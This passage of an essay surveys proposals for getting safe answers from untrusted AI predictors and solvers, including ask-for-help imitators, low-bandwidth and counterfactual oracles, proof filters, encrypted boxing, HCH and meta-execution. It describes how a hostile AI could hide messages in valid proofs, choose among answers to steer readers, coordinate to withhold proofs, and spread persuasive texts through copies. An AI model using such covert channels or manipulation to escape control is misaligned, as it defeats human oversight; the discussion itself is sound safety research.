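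Christiano's general objection to simply removing hypotheses that are cleverer than their user is that this makes the predictor even less capable. He would rather make the predictor reason at least as well as any agent inside its hypotheses. If those agents have noticed that certain decisions matter more than others, the predictor should have noticed too and should use the insight directly, so that it doesn't need to model the agents. This would preserve predictive power, but Christiano doesn't give an algorithm for achieving it.

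A deliberator could write the hypotheses by hand without knowing about the danger. This would protect them only until they got tired of poor forecasts and asked the computer to search for better models. A search that favors short programs that fit the data well is close to the universal prior again.

### Asking the human when the models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a guarantee for a predictor that can go back to the real human. Their imitator has to act as a human demonstrator would and may ask the demonstrator to take over at any point. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen summarizes the method as asking for help when plausible models disagree.

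The imitator starts with a list of models of the human, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the human acts. In each round, it ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human with the remaining probability.

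Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, and the other gives "yes" 40% and "no" 60%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each answer, so it answers "yes" 40% of the time, answers "no" 30% of the time, and asks the human the remaining 30% of the time. If an honest model gave "yes" 100% and a malign one gave "no" 100%, both lower probabilities would be zero and the imitator would always ask. The malign model would then lose all its weight as soon as the human answered "yes".

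The result mainly assumes that the list contains a model that matches the human exactly and that α is well below that model's prior weight, w. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true model. While it keeps that model, it is no more likely than the human to give any particular answer itself. Even counting the rounds in which it asks the human, any answer is at most twice as likely in a single round as it would be from the human alone. These factors can multiply over many rounds, but Cohen and colleagues prove a looser bound, under which events that would be extremely unlikely if the human chose every action remain unlikely with the imitator. This bound also assumes that the environment and the human respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it.

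The guarantee would mean little if the imitator asked every time, so the proof also limits the asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking in round t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then on average

Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

This makes the imitator ask less often over time, though it need not ever stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds.

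### When honest models are a small minority

Suppose the honest model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the human only answers yes or no. To keep the chance of dropping the honest model below 1%, the designers set α to 10⁻⁵. The right-hand side of the formula is then 2 × 10¹⁵ × 24,012, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. The theorem therefore allows an average of up to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ rounds in which the imitator is certain to ask the human a question, and in the sealed-room case each question takes a year.

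The real number is probably far smaller. If there are 1,000 equally weighted models and each gives definite answers, every question eliminates at least one wrong model, so the imitator asks at most 999 times. If about half of the remaining models are wrong each time, it asks only about ten times. Cohen and colleagues ran a simulation in which an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human who normally chose. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. It could have needed about 10⁵⁰ rounds according to the formula. But none of the models in the simulation contained an agent choosing the best moment to deceive.

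Christiano built a case in which the slow elimination happens. There are 1,000 decisions and 1,000 models, one of them honest. On 999 of the decisions, a different bad model raises a false alarm about the safe action while every other model recommends it. On the remaining decision, all 999 bad models recommend the same catastrophe and only the honest one objects. A lone objection can come from either kind of model, so the imitator has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w, the prior weight of a correct model of a human, was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

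Cohen replied that most wrong models fail almost immediately. If the imitator's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true model will have predicted some other text. Only models that predict the human well survive this stage, so what matters afterwards is the ratio of treacherous models to honest ones.

For models that give definite answers, Kosoy sketched a method that makes the ratio explicit. If malign models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the honest one has at least δ, the imitator asks only when the two answers have support within ε of each other, and needs roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 17 questions. Christiano accepted the method for humans who always answer a question the same way. He guessed that the second term would be squared for humans whose answers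 vary, which would raise it from 10 to 100 in this example.

But he suspected the ratio itself could be enormous. If models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't surprise him if the shortest honest one were 100 bits longer than the shortest treacherous one, which would make ε/δ about 10³⁰. Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to stop a single treacherous model, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that anyone could pad that model with meaningless bits to get about 2¹⁰⁰ variants, all simpler than the honest one. Cohen's best guess was that honest models are shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano was not convinced, because a short program can generate and run a longer one, so a program may be shorter than one of its parts. They did not settle the matter, and the guarantee is of practical use only if Cohen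 is roughly right.

The choice of α depends on the same unknown. Suppose a malign model has a weight of 0.999, the honest one has 0.001, and α is 0.01. The imitator drops the honest model, so no disagreement remains and it follows the malign model without asking anybody. A deliberator could adopt the rule "ask when models disagree" without understanding why they might disagree, but to set α safely they would have to know how small the honest model's weight is.

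Asking also limits what the predictor can do. An imitator can't give much wiser answers than the person it imitates, and keeping many models running multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. A deliberator with an unlimited computer can ignore the extra computation, but may have nobody to ask. They don't need to predict themselves, because they can run an accurate simulation of themselves for a year whenever they like. They need predictions of people they have no accurate model of, such as a friend from the world outside, and they can't consult those people.

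The cautious rule may be useful even without a human on call. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, study the practice of training an AI to get rewards while keeping its behavior close to that of a model that predicts a trusted person. They show this can fail when the model is uncertain about the person, and propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

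### Refusing to do what simulators want

The refusal policy that some of Wyeth's readers suggested keeps the prior but changes how the agent acts on it. Suppose simulators use 1 unit of resources to simulate an agent and gain 1,000 if the agent does what they want. They gain a net 999 from an agent that gives in and lose 1 on an agent that never does. If they can predict which kind an agent is, they won't simulate the second kind, and its refusal to take them seriously will turn out to be justified.

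The agent cannot tell a planted belief from any other. In one commenter's example, the agent's world model suddenly predicts that most available actions will lose 10¹⁰ units of utility. The cause might be a malign hypothesis or an actual gas leak. If the agent ignores all such warnings, simulators have no reason to send false ones, but it will also fail to avoid real dangers. Experience can help with false promises, since a reward that never arrives is evidence against the simulators, but an agent that always gives in to threats never learns whether anyone would have carried them out.

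The policy works better for an agent that already knows what it values. Such an agent can act as if it were outside any simulation, because its choices affect much more of the universe if it really is outside. An agent still learning its values is in a worse position, as a participant pointed out in a discussion of Yudkowsky's argument about distant superintelligences. The participant called one such superintelligence Mu, and said the agent might come to believe that the human it is learning from is really a "muman", who looks human but has Mu's values. An idealized deliberator is in a similar position, because its reflection is supposed to settle what it values.

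An ordinary predictor cannot adopt the policy, because it calculates a weighted average of what its hypotheses predict and never chooses between complying and refusing. Its designers could make it ignore hypotheses that contain simulators, but this would be another repair to the prior and would need the filter that nobody can specify. They could also have it choose its forecasts by their consequences, but it would then be an agent with its own goals and would have a reason to give a false forecast whenever that led to a better result.

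Any refusal must therefore come from the person who reads the forecast. In Matolcsi's story, the humans can give extra weight to the possibility that their situation is real, even though the oracle assigns it a very low probability, because they know what the oracle's reasoning rests on. The deliberator in the sealed-room case sees only the word "no", and cannot tell whether it reflects the human's year of thought or a simulator's interests. The deliberator could refuse to act on any forecast that they cannot check, which requires no theory of simulators and gives simulators nothing to gain. However, they would have to give up the forecasts they most wanted, and they would have to adopt the rule before reading any of them, since a text can persuade even someone who had planned to ignore it. The rule also might not keep such texts away, because simulators who write to many users at once have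 little reason to leave out the few who refuse.

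## Asking an untrusted solver: short answers, proofs and answers with no choice in them

A deliberator who refuses every forecast they cannot check can still use checkable answers. Suppose they have a program that is very good at solving problems, but it was found by searching through short programs and may contain a hostile agent. They can sandbox this untrusted solver by filtering its output so that only a restricted part of each result reaches their terminal.

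Christiano discussed such filters in two LessWrong posts in 2010. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the solver is a genie in a bottle that hates humanity and is far cleverer than all human scientists and engineers together. It can speak only through a filter controlled by the bottle's owner. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot reach ours. The genie wants to be released more than anything else. How much it can influence the owner depends on how many different messages would pass the filter.

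### What a short answer can carry

There are 2ᵏ messages of k bits, so one bit allows two messages, five bits allow 32 and 40 bits allow about a trillion. The 1,000-character text against memory erasure takes up to 4,755 bits. A deliberator can imagine reading each of 32 messages and plan a response to each, but can't do this for a trillion.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, a question-answering AI that can choose only from a list of permitted answers. Its users might draw up the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter answers, though nobody knows what that length is.

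The timing of an answer also carries information. If a "yes" or "no" can arrive in any of 600 seconds, the solver can send 1,200 different messages, or slightly more than 10 bits. Christiano's filter therefore accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports when the ten minutes are up.

A length limit keeps out long hypnotic texts, but a one-bit answer can still be false. If the deliberator asks whether people should be free to erase their memories of grief and believes the solver's "no", it has decided the question on the basis of a single bit. The limit controls how many answers the solver can choose from, but not how much damage a wrong answer does, which depends on the question.

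Some questions also let the solver make its own answer true. "Will I still hold this view in a year?" is a bad question for a low-bandwidth oracle, because reading "no" may unsettle the view. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer does not change when someone reads it.

### A valid proof with a message in it

The filter could instead allow answers of any length but print only those that pass a test. For a mathematical theorem, the test is a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. The checker only has to examine the proof it is given, which is a simple task. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is about statements that have neither a proof nor a disproof, so it does not rule out a reliable checker, though some of Christiano's readers thought it did.

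The solver can't get a false theorem past a correct checker, but a true theorem usually has many proofs, and the solver chooses which one to show. A proof with 100 pairs of steps that could come in either order has 2¹⁰⁰ valid versions. If one order stands for 0 and the other for 1, the solver can write a 100-bit message, or 20 letters at five bits each, and the checker will accept the proof whatever the message is. The deliberator would have to decode this message to read it, but the solver also chooses the names of variables and intermediate results, which could spell out words directly. Christiano worried that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might contain a threat that tricked its readers into giving the genie more influence.

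The filter could rename the variables and sort the interchangeable steps before printing anything. This removes the choices its designer thought of, but the solver can still choose between different lines of argument. Requiring a canonical form removes those choices too, because it uses a rule that picks one of the valid solutions. For example, the filter might accept only the shortest proof or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in dictionary order.

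Factoring is a simpler case. The number 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and has six divisors besides 1 and itself, so a solver asked for any of them can convey about 2.6 bits by its choice. A product of 20 different primes has 1,048,574 such divisors, enough for nearly 20 bits. If the question is the *smallest prime* factor of 1,001, the only correct answer is 7. The filter can check such answers even for enormous numbers. It takes the full list of prime factors from the solver, checks that each is prime and that their product is the original number, and prints the smallest. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list, so the solver has no choice of answer.

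A deliberator with an unlimited computer can find a canonical proof without any solver. They go through all strings from the shortest upwards, run the checker on each one and print the first that passes. The search never runs the strings as programs, so it creates no agents. Under the million-year cap on running time, the search would only reach strings of about 100 bits, which is too short for most interesting proofs. A deliberator who kept the cap, or anyone with a real computer, would need a cleverer solver.

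An answer can be harmful even if it is the only correct one. A request for "the most convincing 1,000-character text against memory erasure, or the first in dictionary order if several tie" also has exactly one correct answer. No hostile agent chose that text, but the request still selects it for its effect on the reader. Christiano similarly warns that generic solutions can be dangerous. If almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity, a cure that no genie had picked would still be deadly.

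### Getting the solver to give the canonical proof

Proving that a proof is the shortest can be much harder than proving the theorem, so Christiano looked for a way to get the canonical proof without asking the genie to prove it was canonical. In his procedure, the filter reports only whether a genie supplied a valid proof of the kind requested. The owner asks a fresh genie each question, releases it if it succeeds and destroys it if it fails. The first genie must find a proof of length 1, the next a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then works out the proof one bit at a time.

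Suppose the shortest proofs are the four-bit strings 0110, 1001 and 1011. The owner asks for a proof beginning with 0 and gets a "yes". The answer for 00 is "no", so the proof must begin with 01. The answer for 010 is also "no", which leaves 011, and one more question gives 0110. No genie can cause a false "yes", because the filter returns "yes" only after it receives a valid proof.

This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano also described a version that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. It finds the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, then adds random conditions that each rule out about half of the remaining valid proofs. Twenty conditions would cut a million proofs down to about one, and the filter could then print that proof in full because the genie would have no other to offer.

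The weakness is that a genie can withhold a proof. If the genies prefer 1011 because it contains their message, one of them has to stay silent when the owner asks about 0, and another when the owner asks about 100. Those two genies die, and the owner receives a valid proof with no sign that anything went wrong. Christiano argued that no genie would sacrifice itself, because each cared most about its own release. Critics replied that the genies could coordinate without communicating, since each could work out how the others would reason. One critic added that the genies might commit to such a plan before knowing which of them would die. Christiano later agreed that the scheme doesn't work.

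Computer scientists have found guarantees that don't depend on the solver's motives. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017), Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden study exchanges between a verifier with limited computing power and an untrusted prover with unlimited power. In a pseudo-deterministic proof, even a dishonest prover has only a small chance of making the verifier accept anything other than the canonical solution.

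Goldwasser and colleagues' main example uses two networks that are identical except for the labels on their points. The verifier wants a way of matching the points, and there may be many. The prover supplies the first one in dictionary order and shows that no earlier one works, by proving that certain modified versions of the networks do not match. This takes a fixed number of rounds of messages, however large the networks are. They also show that a fixed number is probably not enough for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of rounds can grow with the problem, a powerful enough prover can show that a solution comes first in dictionary order. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) treats easier problems, for which the verifier can confirm a canonical solution much faster than it could find one.

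The prover has many choices about what messages to send during such an exchange, so a deliberator should have a program conduct it and print only the final answer. The prover can still fail deliberately, so it can choose between giving the canonical answer and giving none.

### A hundred small answers

That remaining choice becomes important when the deliberator asks many questions. If the solver has c₁ acceptable answers to the first question, c₂ to the second and so on, the number of sequences it can produce is

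c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

If nobody can check a solver's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, the solver can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of answers, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. One hundred proofs with 20 bits of freedom in each can carry 2,000 bits. If every answer is canonical but the solver can withhold any of them, there are again 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers and gaps. A deliberator who stops for good at the first gap reduces this to 101 patterns, but they will also stop the first time a problem is too hard for the solver. Without such a rule, a solver that sends one bit per round could send a little more than a million characters over 5 million rounds, about as much text as a long novel.

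The deliberator usually chooses each question based on earlier answers, which gives the solver more control. If they write down 100 yes-or-no questions in advance, they will ask only those. If each question depends on all the answers before it, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 questions they might ask, and the solver's answers determine which 100 they reach. An answer about whether grief deepens later friendships might lead to a question about friendship, then to one about loyalty. After 100 plausible steps, the deliberator could hold a view of memory erasure that they would have rejected if they had seen where the questions were going. A fixed list prevents this steering, but it also prevents the deliberator from following up on what they learn.

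Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how short, safe messages could combine into a dangerous one. Suppose users are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but nobody has shown that all 32 × 32 combinations of these messages are safe. If the users can verify the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can test only the complete answer, the two oracles may each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore favour questions with parts that users can verify separately, and they would reward an oracle only for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by planning a sequence. A deliberator could also split a long answer among copies of themselves so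 that no single reader sees all of it.

### Running the solver under encryption

These limits assume that nothing except the filtered result reaches anyone. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggested enforcing this with fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it. The solver runs in encrypted form, and the filter tests its encrypted output. The operators then decrypt a single bit showing whether the output passed, and decrypt the output only if it did. To anyone without the key, the run looks the same as that of a harmless program.

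This holds only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Willison (2026) leaves open the possibility that AI will undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. The box also doesn't prevent the problem Christiano noted, that if a question has several valid answers, the solver can influence people by choosing which one to give.

According to *FHE Can't Save Us*, the encryption makes computation between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times slower. The slowdown is far greater in one of its examples, where multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes around nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for unencrypted ones. A commenter on the post recommended secure multi-party computation, which divides the work so that no participant sees all of it, and said it was several orders of magnitude faster.

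An idealized deliberator doesn't need encryption. Their computer is a mathematical definition, so a program on it gives off no heat or radio signals that could carry information, and they can discard everything except the filter's output. Encryption would be useless anyway, because a solver with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key.

### An answer that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, restricts the solver's motive and leaves the length of its answers unlimited. After the oracle writes an answer, a random process decides whether anyone will see it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, in which case nobody reads the answer and an automatic system waits to learn the truth, then rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the quantity in question,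 o is the oracle's answer and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when the oracle's answer o equals the expected value of F. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by persuading a reader and does best by giving the value it expects F to have if the answer goes unread.

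Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea of a counterfactual oracle with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been if nobody had read it, plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read the prediction. An oracle designed to be accurate after people read its answer would predict 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts the profit if nobody reads its answer, which is 6, and the profit becomes 7.8 when people do read it. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the predictions people read.

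A deliberator could use such an oracle to predict what they would conclude after a year of thought. After an erasure, the system would simulate them for a year without showing them the answer, then compare their conclusion with it. The virus V spreads because people read it and then repeat it, so this comparison would not support it. But if the simulated person consults another oracle during the year, V can spread through that one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first may anticipate that they will read the second's answer.

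The guarantee applies to a solver that pursues the reward. A malign hypothesis inside a predictor aims to influence what the reader does, and it can accept a small risk of a bad score. If 1% of answers are erased, a lie told only on one decisive question has a 99% chance of reaching the deliberator. Raising the rate to 50% would stop half of such lies but would also erase half of the deliberator's answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses to choose its answer, so users lose no answers. That world must still contain a way to measure the truth.

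### Questions about value

The question about memory erasure has a one-bit answer, but a program could check that answer only if it already contained the account of value that the deliberator is trying to work out. The deliberator could check a prediction of what they would conclude after a year alone only by simulating the year, and then they wouldn't need the solver.

Christiano originally hoped to use the cryptographic box to have a hostile AI design a friendly one and prove that it was friendly. One critic doubted that people could verify a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano thought this underestimated how much a superintelligence could prove, but he acknowledged that defining "friendly" in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem.

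Another commenter proposed asking the AI for a textbook on the theory of friendliness, since people usually share solutions to philosophical problems that way. Several generations of researchers could each rewrite it for the next, to try to break up any manipulative patterns. Christiano replied that a book able to hijack its reader could also make that reader write an equally harmful one. A textbook is also long, no program can check its philosophy, and the AI would choose every example.

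The deliberator can still get reliable help with parts of the problem. They might write ten moral principles in a formal language and ask the solver to prove that the principles contradict each other. The filter would check the proof and report only whether it was valid. A "yes" would show that the deliberator cannot keep all ten principles as written, but they would have to decide for themselves which one to change.

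## Asking copies of oneself: harmful messages and the defence of splitting questions up

A deliberator who trusts no solver can still give part of the work to copies of themselves, who share their values and have no wish to deceive them. Christiano turned this idea into HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In effect the person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. In 2016 Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition anyone had found of a person's enlightened judgement, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

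HCH is defined much like the oracle J, but it is easier to think about as a finite tree. Suppose each copy works for two weeks and may send out 16 questions, and the copies five levels below the deliberator have to answer without help. Counting the deliberator, the tree then holds 1,118,481 people, who together do about 43,000 years of work. Since the tree ends, no answer depends on itself, so the equation J = R[J] can no longer select for the virus V. But a copy can still read a harmful text and pass it on.

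Developers could approximate such a tree with real AI by training a model to imitate one person's answers, giving that person the model as an assistant, and training the next model on the answers the two produce together.

### Many readers with the same weakness

Christiano distinguishes accidents from attacks. Suppose that on one day in a million, a copy has an irresistible urge to destroy the world. If three copies answer every question independently and the majority decides, at least two of them will have the urge on only about three days in a trillion. Majority voting doesn't protect against an argument that would persuade any copy to sabotage the work, because if all the copies read it, their failures are no longer independent.

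Together, the copies in a larger tree also come across more arguments. If one copy in ten million finds a text that turns them against the group, the tree of 1.1 million copies has about an 11% chance of containing such a copy. With two more levels, the tree has about 286 million copies, and on average about 29 of them would find such a text.

The damage then depends on how often readers pass a text on. A copy who finds the text against memory erasure overwhelming may treat it as the most important consideration and quote it in two of their 16 questions. If every reader does the same, 1,024 copies will read it ten levels further down. If readers pass it on only half the time, and only once, it will almost certainly die out. Each copy reports to only one other person, so answers travel upwards along a single path, but that path leads to the deliberator.

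A copy can mislead the others while still sharing their values. One critic of HCH imagined a copy who knows that the world will end unless they output "42", and who is then asked "What is the capital of France?" A good person would answer "42". Similarly, a copy who decides that the deliberator is working on the wrong question may slant an answer to push them towards a better one. The deliberator would be wrong to read that answer as a straightforward reply.

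### Adversarial questions and attractors

David Udell, who studied this problem as a PhD student in philosophy, calls a question adversarial if it changes a researcher's goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. Political manifestos have done this to many people, but Udell expects a carefully chosen and forewarned researcher to resist them. Threats are more worrying. For example, a copy of the researcher might use a theorem prover to check a model of the world and get back a valid proof that many simulated copies of them will suffer torture forever unless they act in a certain way. The copy might then check the proof, find no mistake, and give in. Udell also thinks that some short strings of apparent nonsense could probably change a reader's goals. People have read only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, and the brain did not evolve to be secure.

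Udell thinks that copies would seldom come across such questions by accident, and that the larger danger is a process inside the tree that searches for them. Similarly, someone who reads library books at random is much less likely to convert to an ideology than someone who reads books a recruiter has chosen.

Udell proposes several precautions. A rulebook would forbid open-ended searches and require copies to decline political questions and questions about decision theory. A limit on message length would keep long persuasive texts from spreading. A second copy could also read each copy's working notes for signs of trouble, which would roughly double the computation needed. Udell thinks these measures make the problem tractable. Wei Dai asked whether the rulebook meant giving up hope of any help with moral and social progress. Udell accepted that it did, at least for a first system meant to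 help design a better one. An idealized deliberator can't postpone moral questions in this way, because answering them is the purpose of the deliberation. If copies had to decline anything political, they would probably have to decline the question about erasing memories of grief.

The length limit has a weakness too. Udell thinks converting someone to a new view of the world is much harder in 280 characters than in a book, though perhaps not impossible, and finds it very hard to see how a sentence of six common words could do it. But the critic with the "42" example pointed out that the first message only has to get its reader to ask a question whose answer continues the conversion.

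Another researcher thought that attractors, not adversarial questions, were the danger to concentrate on. An attractor is a set of messages such that a person who reads one of them tends to write another. Very sad text could be an example, if a copy who reads it writes sad questions and sad answers. For an attractor to last, a person who reads a slightly altered version must tend to write something closer to the original. A pattern of flashing lights that forces viewers to copy it would spread badly, since a small copying error could destroy its effect. The researcher expected strong attractors to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11", such as jokes too funny not to share, seductive conspiracy theories, or apparent solutions to the whole problem.

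The least conspicuous kind of harmful message is a way of framing a question. Suppose a copy near the bottom of the tree describes memory erasure as a choice between comfort and honesty. The copy above reads several thoughtful paragraphs about honesty and organizes their own answer around the same contrast, even if they never repeat the phrase. If each reader has a 90% chance of keeping the framing, it has a 59% chance of passing through five levels to the deliberator. At 99%, the chance is 95%. The deliberator is unlikely to notice anything wrong because they could easily have framed the question that way themselves, though they might have found another framing just as natural if they had started differently.

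Udell agreed that adversarial questions would matter less than attractors as long as nothing in the tree was searching for such questions. Rules against dangerous searches do little about attractors, which need no adversary. If a deliberator who recognizes the danger tells the copies to look as widely as they can for arguments that could change their mind, the arguments that reach the top will include the ones copies are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are sound.

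One commenter replied that the same is true of ordinary research, since if a good enough imitation of us is bound to end up in some strange attractor, our own thinking probably is too. The researcher agreed that ordinary thinking may have attractors, but saw three main differences. Everyone in HCH has the same psychology, a written message carries far less than a person's memory carries from one day to the next, and copies are expected to send back an answer, whereas a person can end the day without one. Several commenters suggested replacing the single human with a group of different people. This would probably weaken attractors that depend on one person's quirks, but the group's conclusions would then define the values, and its members would need a way to settle their disagreements.

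### A search inside the tree

Udell's agreement depended on keeping adversaries out, which the copies may have trouble doing if they want to solve hard problems. A mathematician sometimes finds a solution in a flash of insight, which nobody can divide into 16 smaller questions. Christiano suggests that a group could compensate by generating a vast number of candidate solutions and evaluating each one. He concedes that this brute-force search may produce a candidate that attacks whoever evaluates it.

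Suppose the copies examine 10¹² candidates, and one in 10¹⁰ is a text that makes its reader call it brilliant. The copies will read about 100 of these texts, and if they keep the candidate with the best review, it will probably be one of the 100. As with siren worlds, the search selects for approval, so such a text can win even if no one designed it. The copies might also search for theories that predict their data well and find one that does so because it contains an agent.

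Christiano answers that the copies can put much more work into evaluating a candidate than into finding it. A million copies could examine a candidate that one copy generated in a minute. If a theory contains an agent, the agent's thoughts also consist of steps, and the copies can try to check whether any of those steps are plans to subvert them. This helps only if the copies can check the steps without exposing themselves to the attack, so it depends on whether they can evaluate something that none of them reads in full.

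### How to handle a text that nobody reads

Security amplification means combining many copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. Developers would apply the procedure repeatedly, training a new agent to imitate the group and then building a group out of copies of the new agent. Each round should multiply the difficulty of an attack. The procedure has to work against weaknesses nobody has identified, because an attacker may be cleverer than the defenders. It also has to start with a fairly secure person, because if random questions often made people misbehave, combining them into a group probably wouldn't make them secure.

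Christiano's procedure for this is meta-execution, in which no copy looks at the whole input. The basic unit is a message, a short text with pointers to other messages or to copies who can answer questions about them. Instead of the 1,000-character text against memory erasure, a copy might see only "Does [A] give a good reason to reject [B]?" The copy can open a pointer, create another copy, or send a message and read the reply, and finishes by writing an answer, which may also contain pointers.

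The copy might begin by asking how many sentences [A] contains. Another copy finds that there are nine, and returns nine pointers without reading the sentences they point to. The first copy then asks what kind of claim each sentence makes. One reply is "[C] says that [D] causes [E]", and further copies look into [D] and [E]. Between them the copies look at every word, though no single copy sees more than a few words together.

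Messages never change once written. When a copy reads something, the process keeps the version of that copy from before the reading as well as the one from after, so a harmful sentence doesn't have to affect whoever reads the next one. The process starts with a budget of perhaps a billion operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and a copy who asks a question must hand over part of their remaining budget with it. A copy whose budget runs out must reply at once.

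Christiano hopes that splitting questions up will protect the copies because an attacker controls only the original text. The copies choose how to describe it to one another, and they try to avoid descriptions that might affect them badly. The attacker therefore has to find a text that is still harmful after all these redescriptions. Splitting everything into single words would be extremely slow, so a first round might only divide a long text into sentences, which later rounds could divide into words.

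### A magic phrase and a broken intuition

Christiano tries the procedure on three imaginary weaknesses. In the simplest, a copy fails whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". He makes the case harder by supposing that just thinking of the phrase makes a copy fail. A copy who reads the letters one at a time might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest and fail.

With meta-execution, one copy sees the word "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire". The copy who puts the meaning together sees something like "[x] does not have the property [y]", where [y] points to an activity. That copy can understand that somebody isn't doing something without ever reading the phrase. The attacker could still try to get a copy to write the phrase unprompted, for instance by making solitaire relevant to the question. To make this harder, copies can choose their wording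 at random. If there are 20 equally natural ways to make the point, the phrase comes up 5% of the time. If the group runs the process three times and takes the majority answer, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. But Christiano accepts that the procedure probably couldn't help if the magic phrase were as common as "one more".

A broken intuition is different because it has no steps that the copy can split up. The copy asks itself a question, gets a reaction and can't explain it. Most such reactions may be sound, but a person considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could arrange an argument so that its conclusion depends on that one reaction.

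Christiano would check the reaction in several ways. The group can put the question to many copies, varying the details at random. If 90 of 100 copies think a widower may erase a painful memory, and ten panic over versions in which he loses the memory of a child's face, the pattern is informative. The group can also ask whether there is some reason to distrust intuitions about the case, without showing anyone the case in full. It can treat even a very strong reaction as only one piece of evidence. If a weakness remains after these checks, Christiano doubts that we have clear grounds for calling it a weakness. This is a difficulty for questions of value, because the ten copies' panic may be the only sign that something precious is at stake.

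### An argument that passes every review

Christiano's remaining example is an unreasonably compelling argument. He trusts a careful person to learn from arguments that humans make, but more powerful minds might be able to argue people into almost anything. Copies can't protect themselves by handling the words carefully, because they eventually have to judge whether the argument is any good.

The copies can try to judge an argument abstractly. A copy who sees "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" would decide how to check this before looking at what is inside the brackets. Other copies then review the record of how the group reached its verdict. By Christiano's test for manipulation, the verdict is sound if people who fully understood this record would still think it right to be convinced.

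If the verdict is wrong, a copy may have replied that [x] follows only because something in a single step was unreasonably convincing. Another round of splitting can deal with this by breaking that step into smaller ones. Alternatively, the reviewers may have misjudged whether a series of steps like that should convince anyone. This is harder to fix, because the group can review the review, but the reviewers may make the same mistake again. Christiano considered the extreme case of an argument that passes every such check, which would be a fixed point of the procedure.

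A fixed point limits how much security amplification can provide. Suppose an attacker needs 10⁸ attempts to find a text that works on one person, and each round of amplification makes this 100 times as hard. Four rounds raise the number of attempts to 10¹⁶. If the attacker can find a fixed point in 10¹⁶ attempts, further rounds add no security, because the same text works however many levels of review the group adds.

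Christiano found it hard to construct a plainly wrong argument of this kind, but arguments about how to reason might come close. For example, a copy might accept a case against memory erasure that rests on the premise that deep feelings about grief should outrank any analysis of them. A reviewer reads in the record that the copy gave more weight to a feeling than to three objections, but has also come to accept the premise and sees nothing wrong with this. Many thoughtful people hold a premise like this, so it isn't plainly wrong, and Christiano could reply that the copies have been convinced for reasons they endorse. Someone who rejects the premise would say that the argument has disabled the only procedure that could have exposed it. More levels of review won't settle which of them is right.

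### Measuring how complex an attack is

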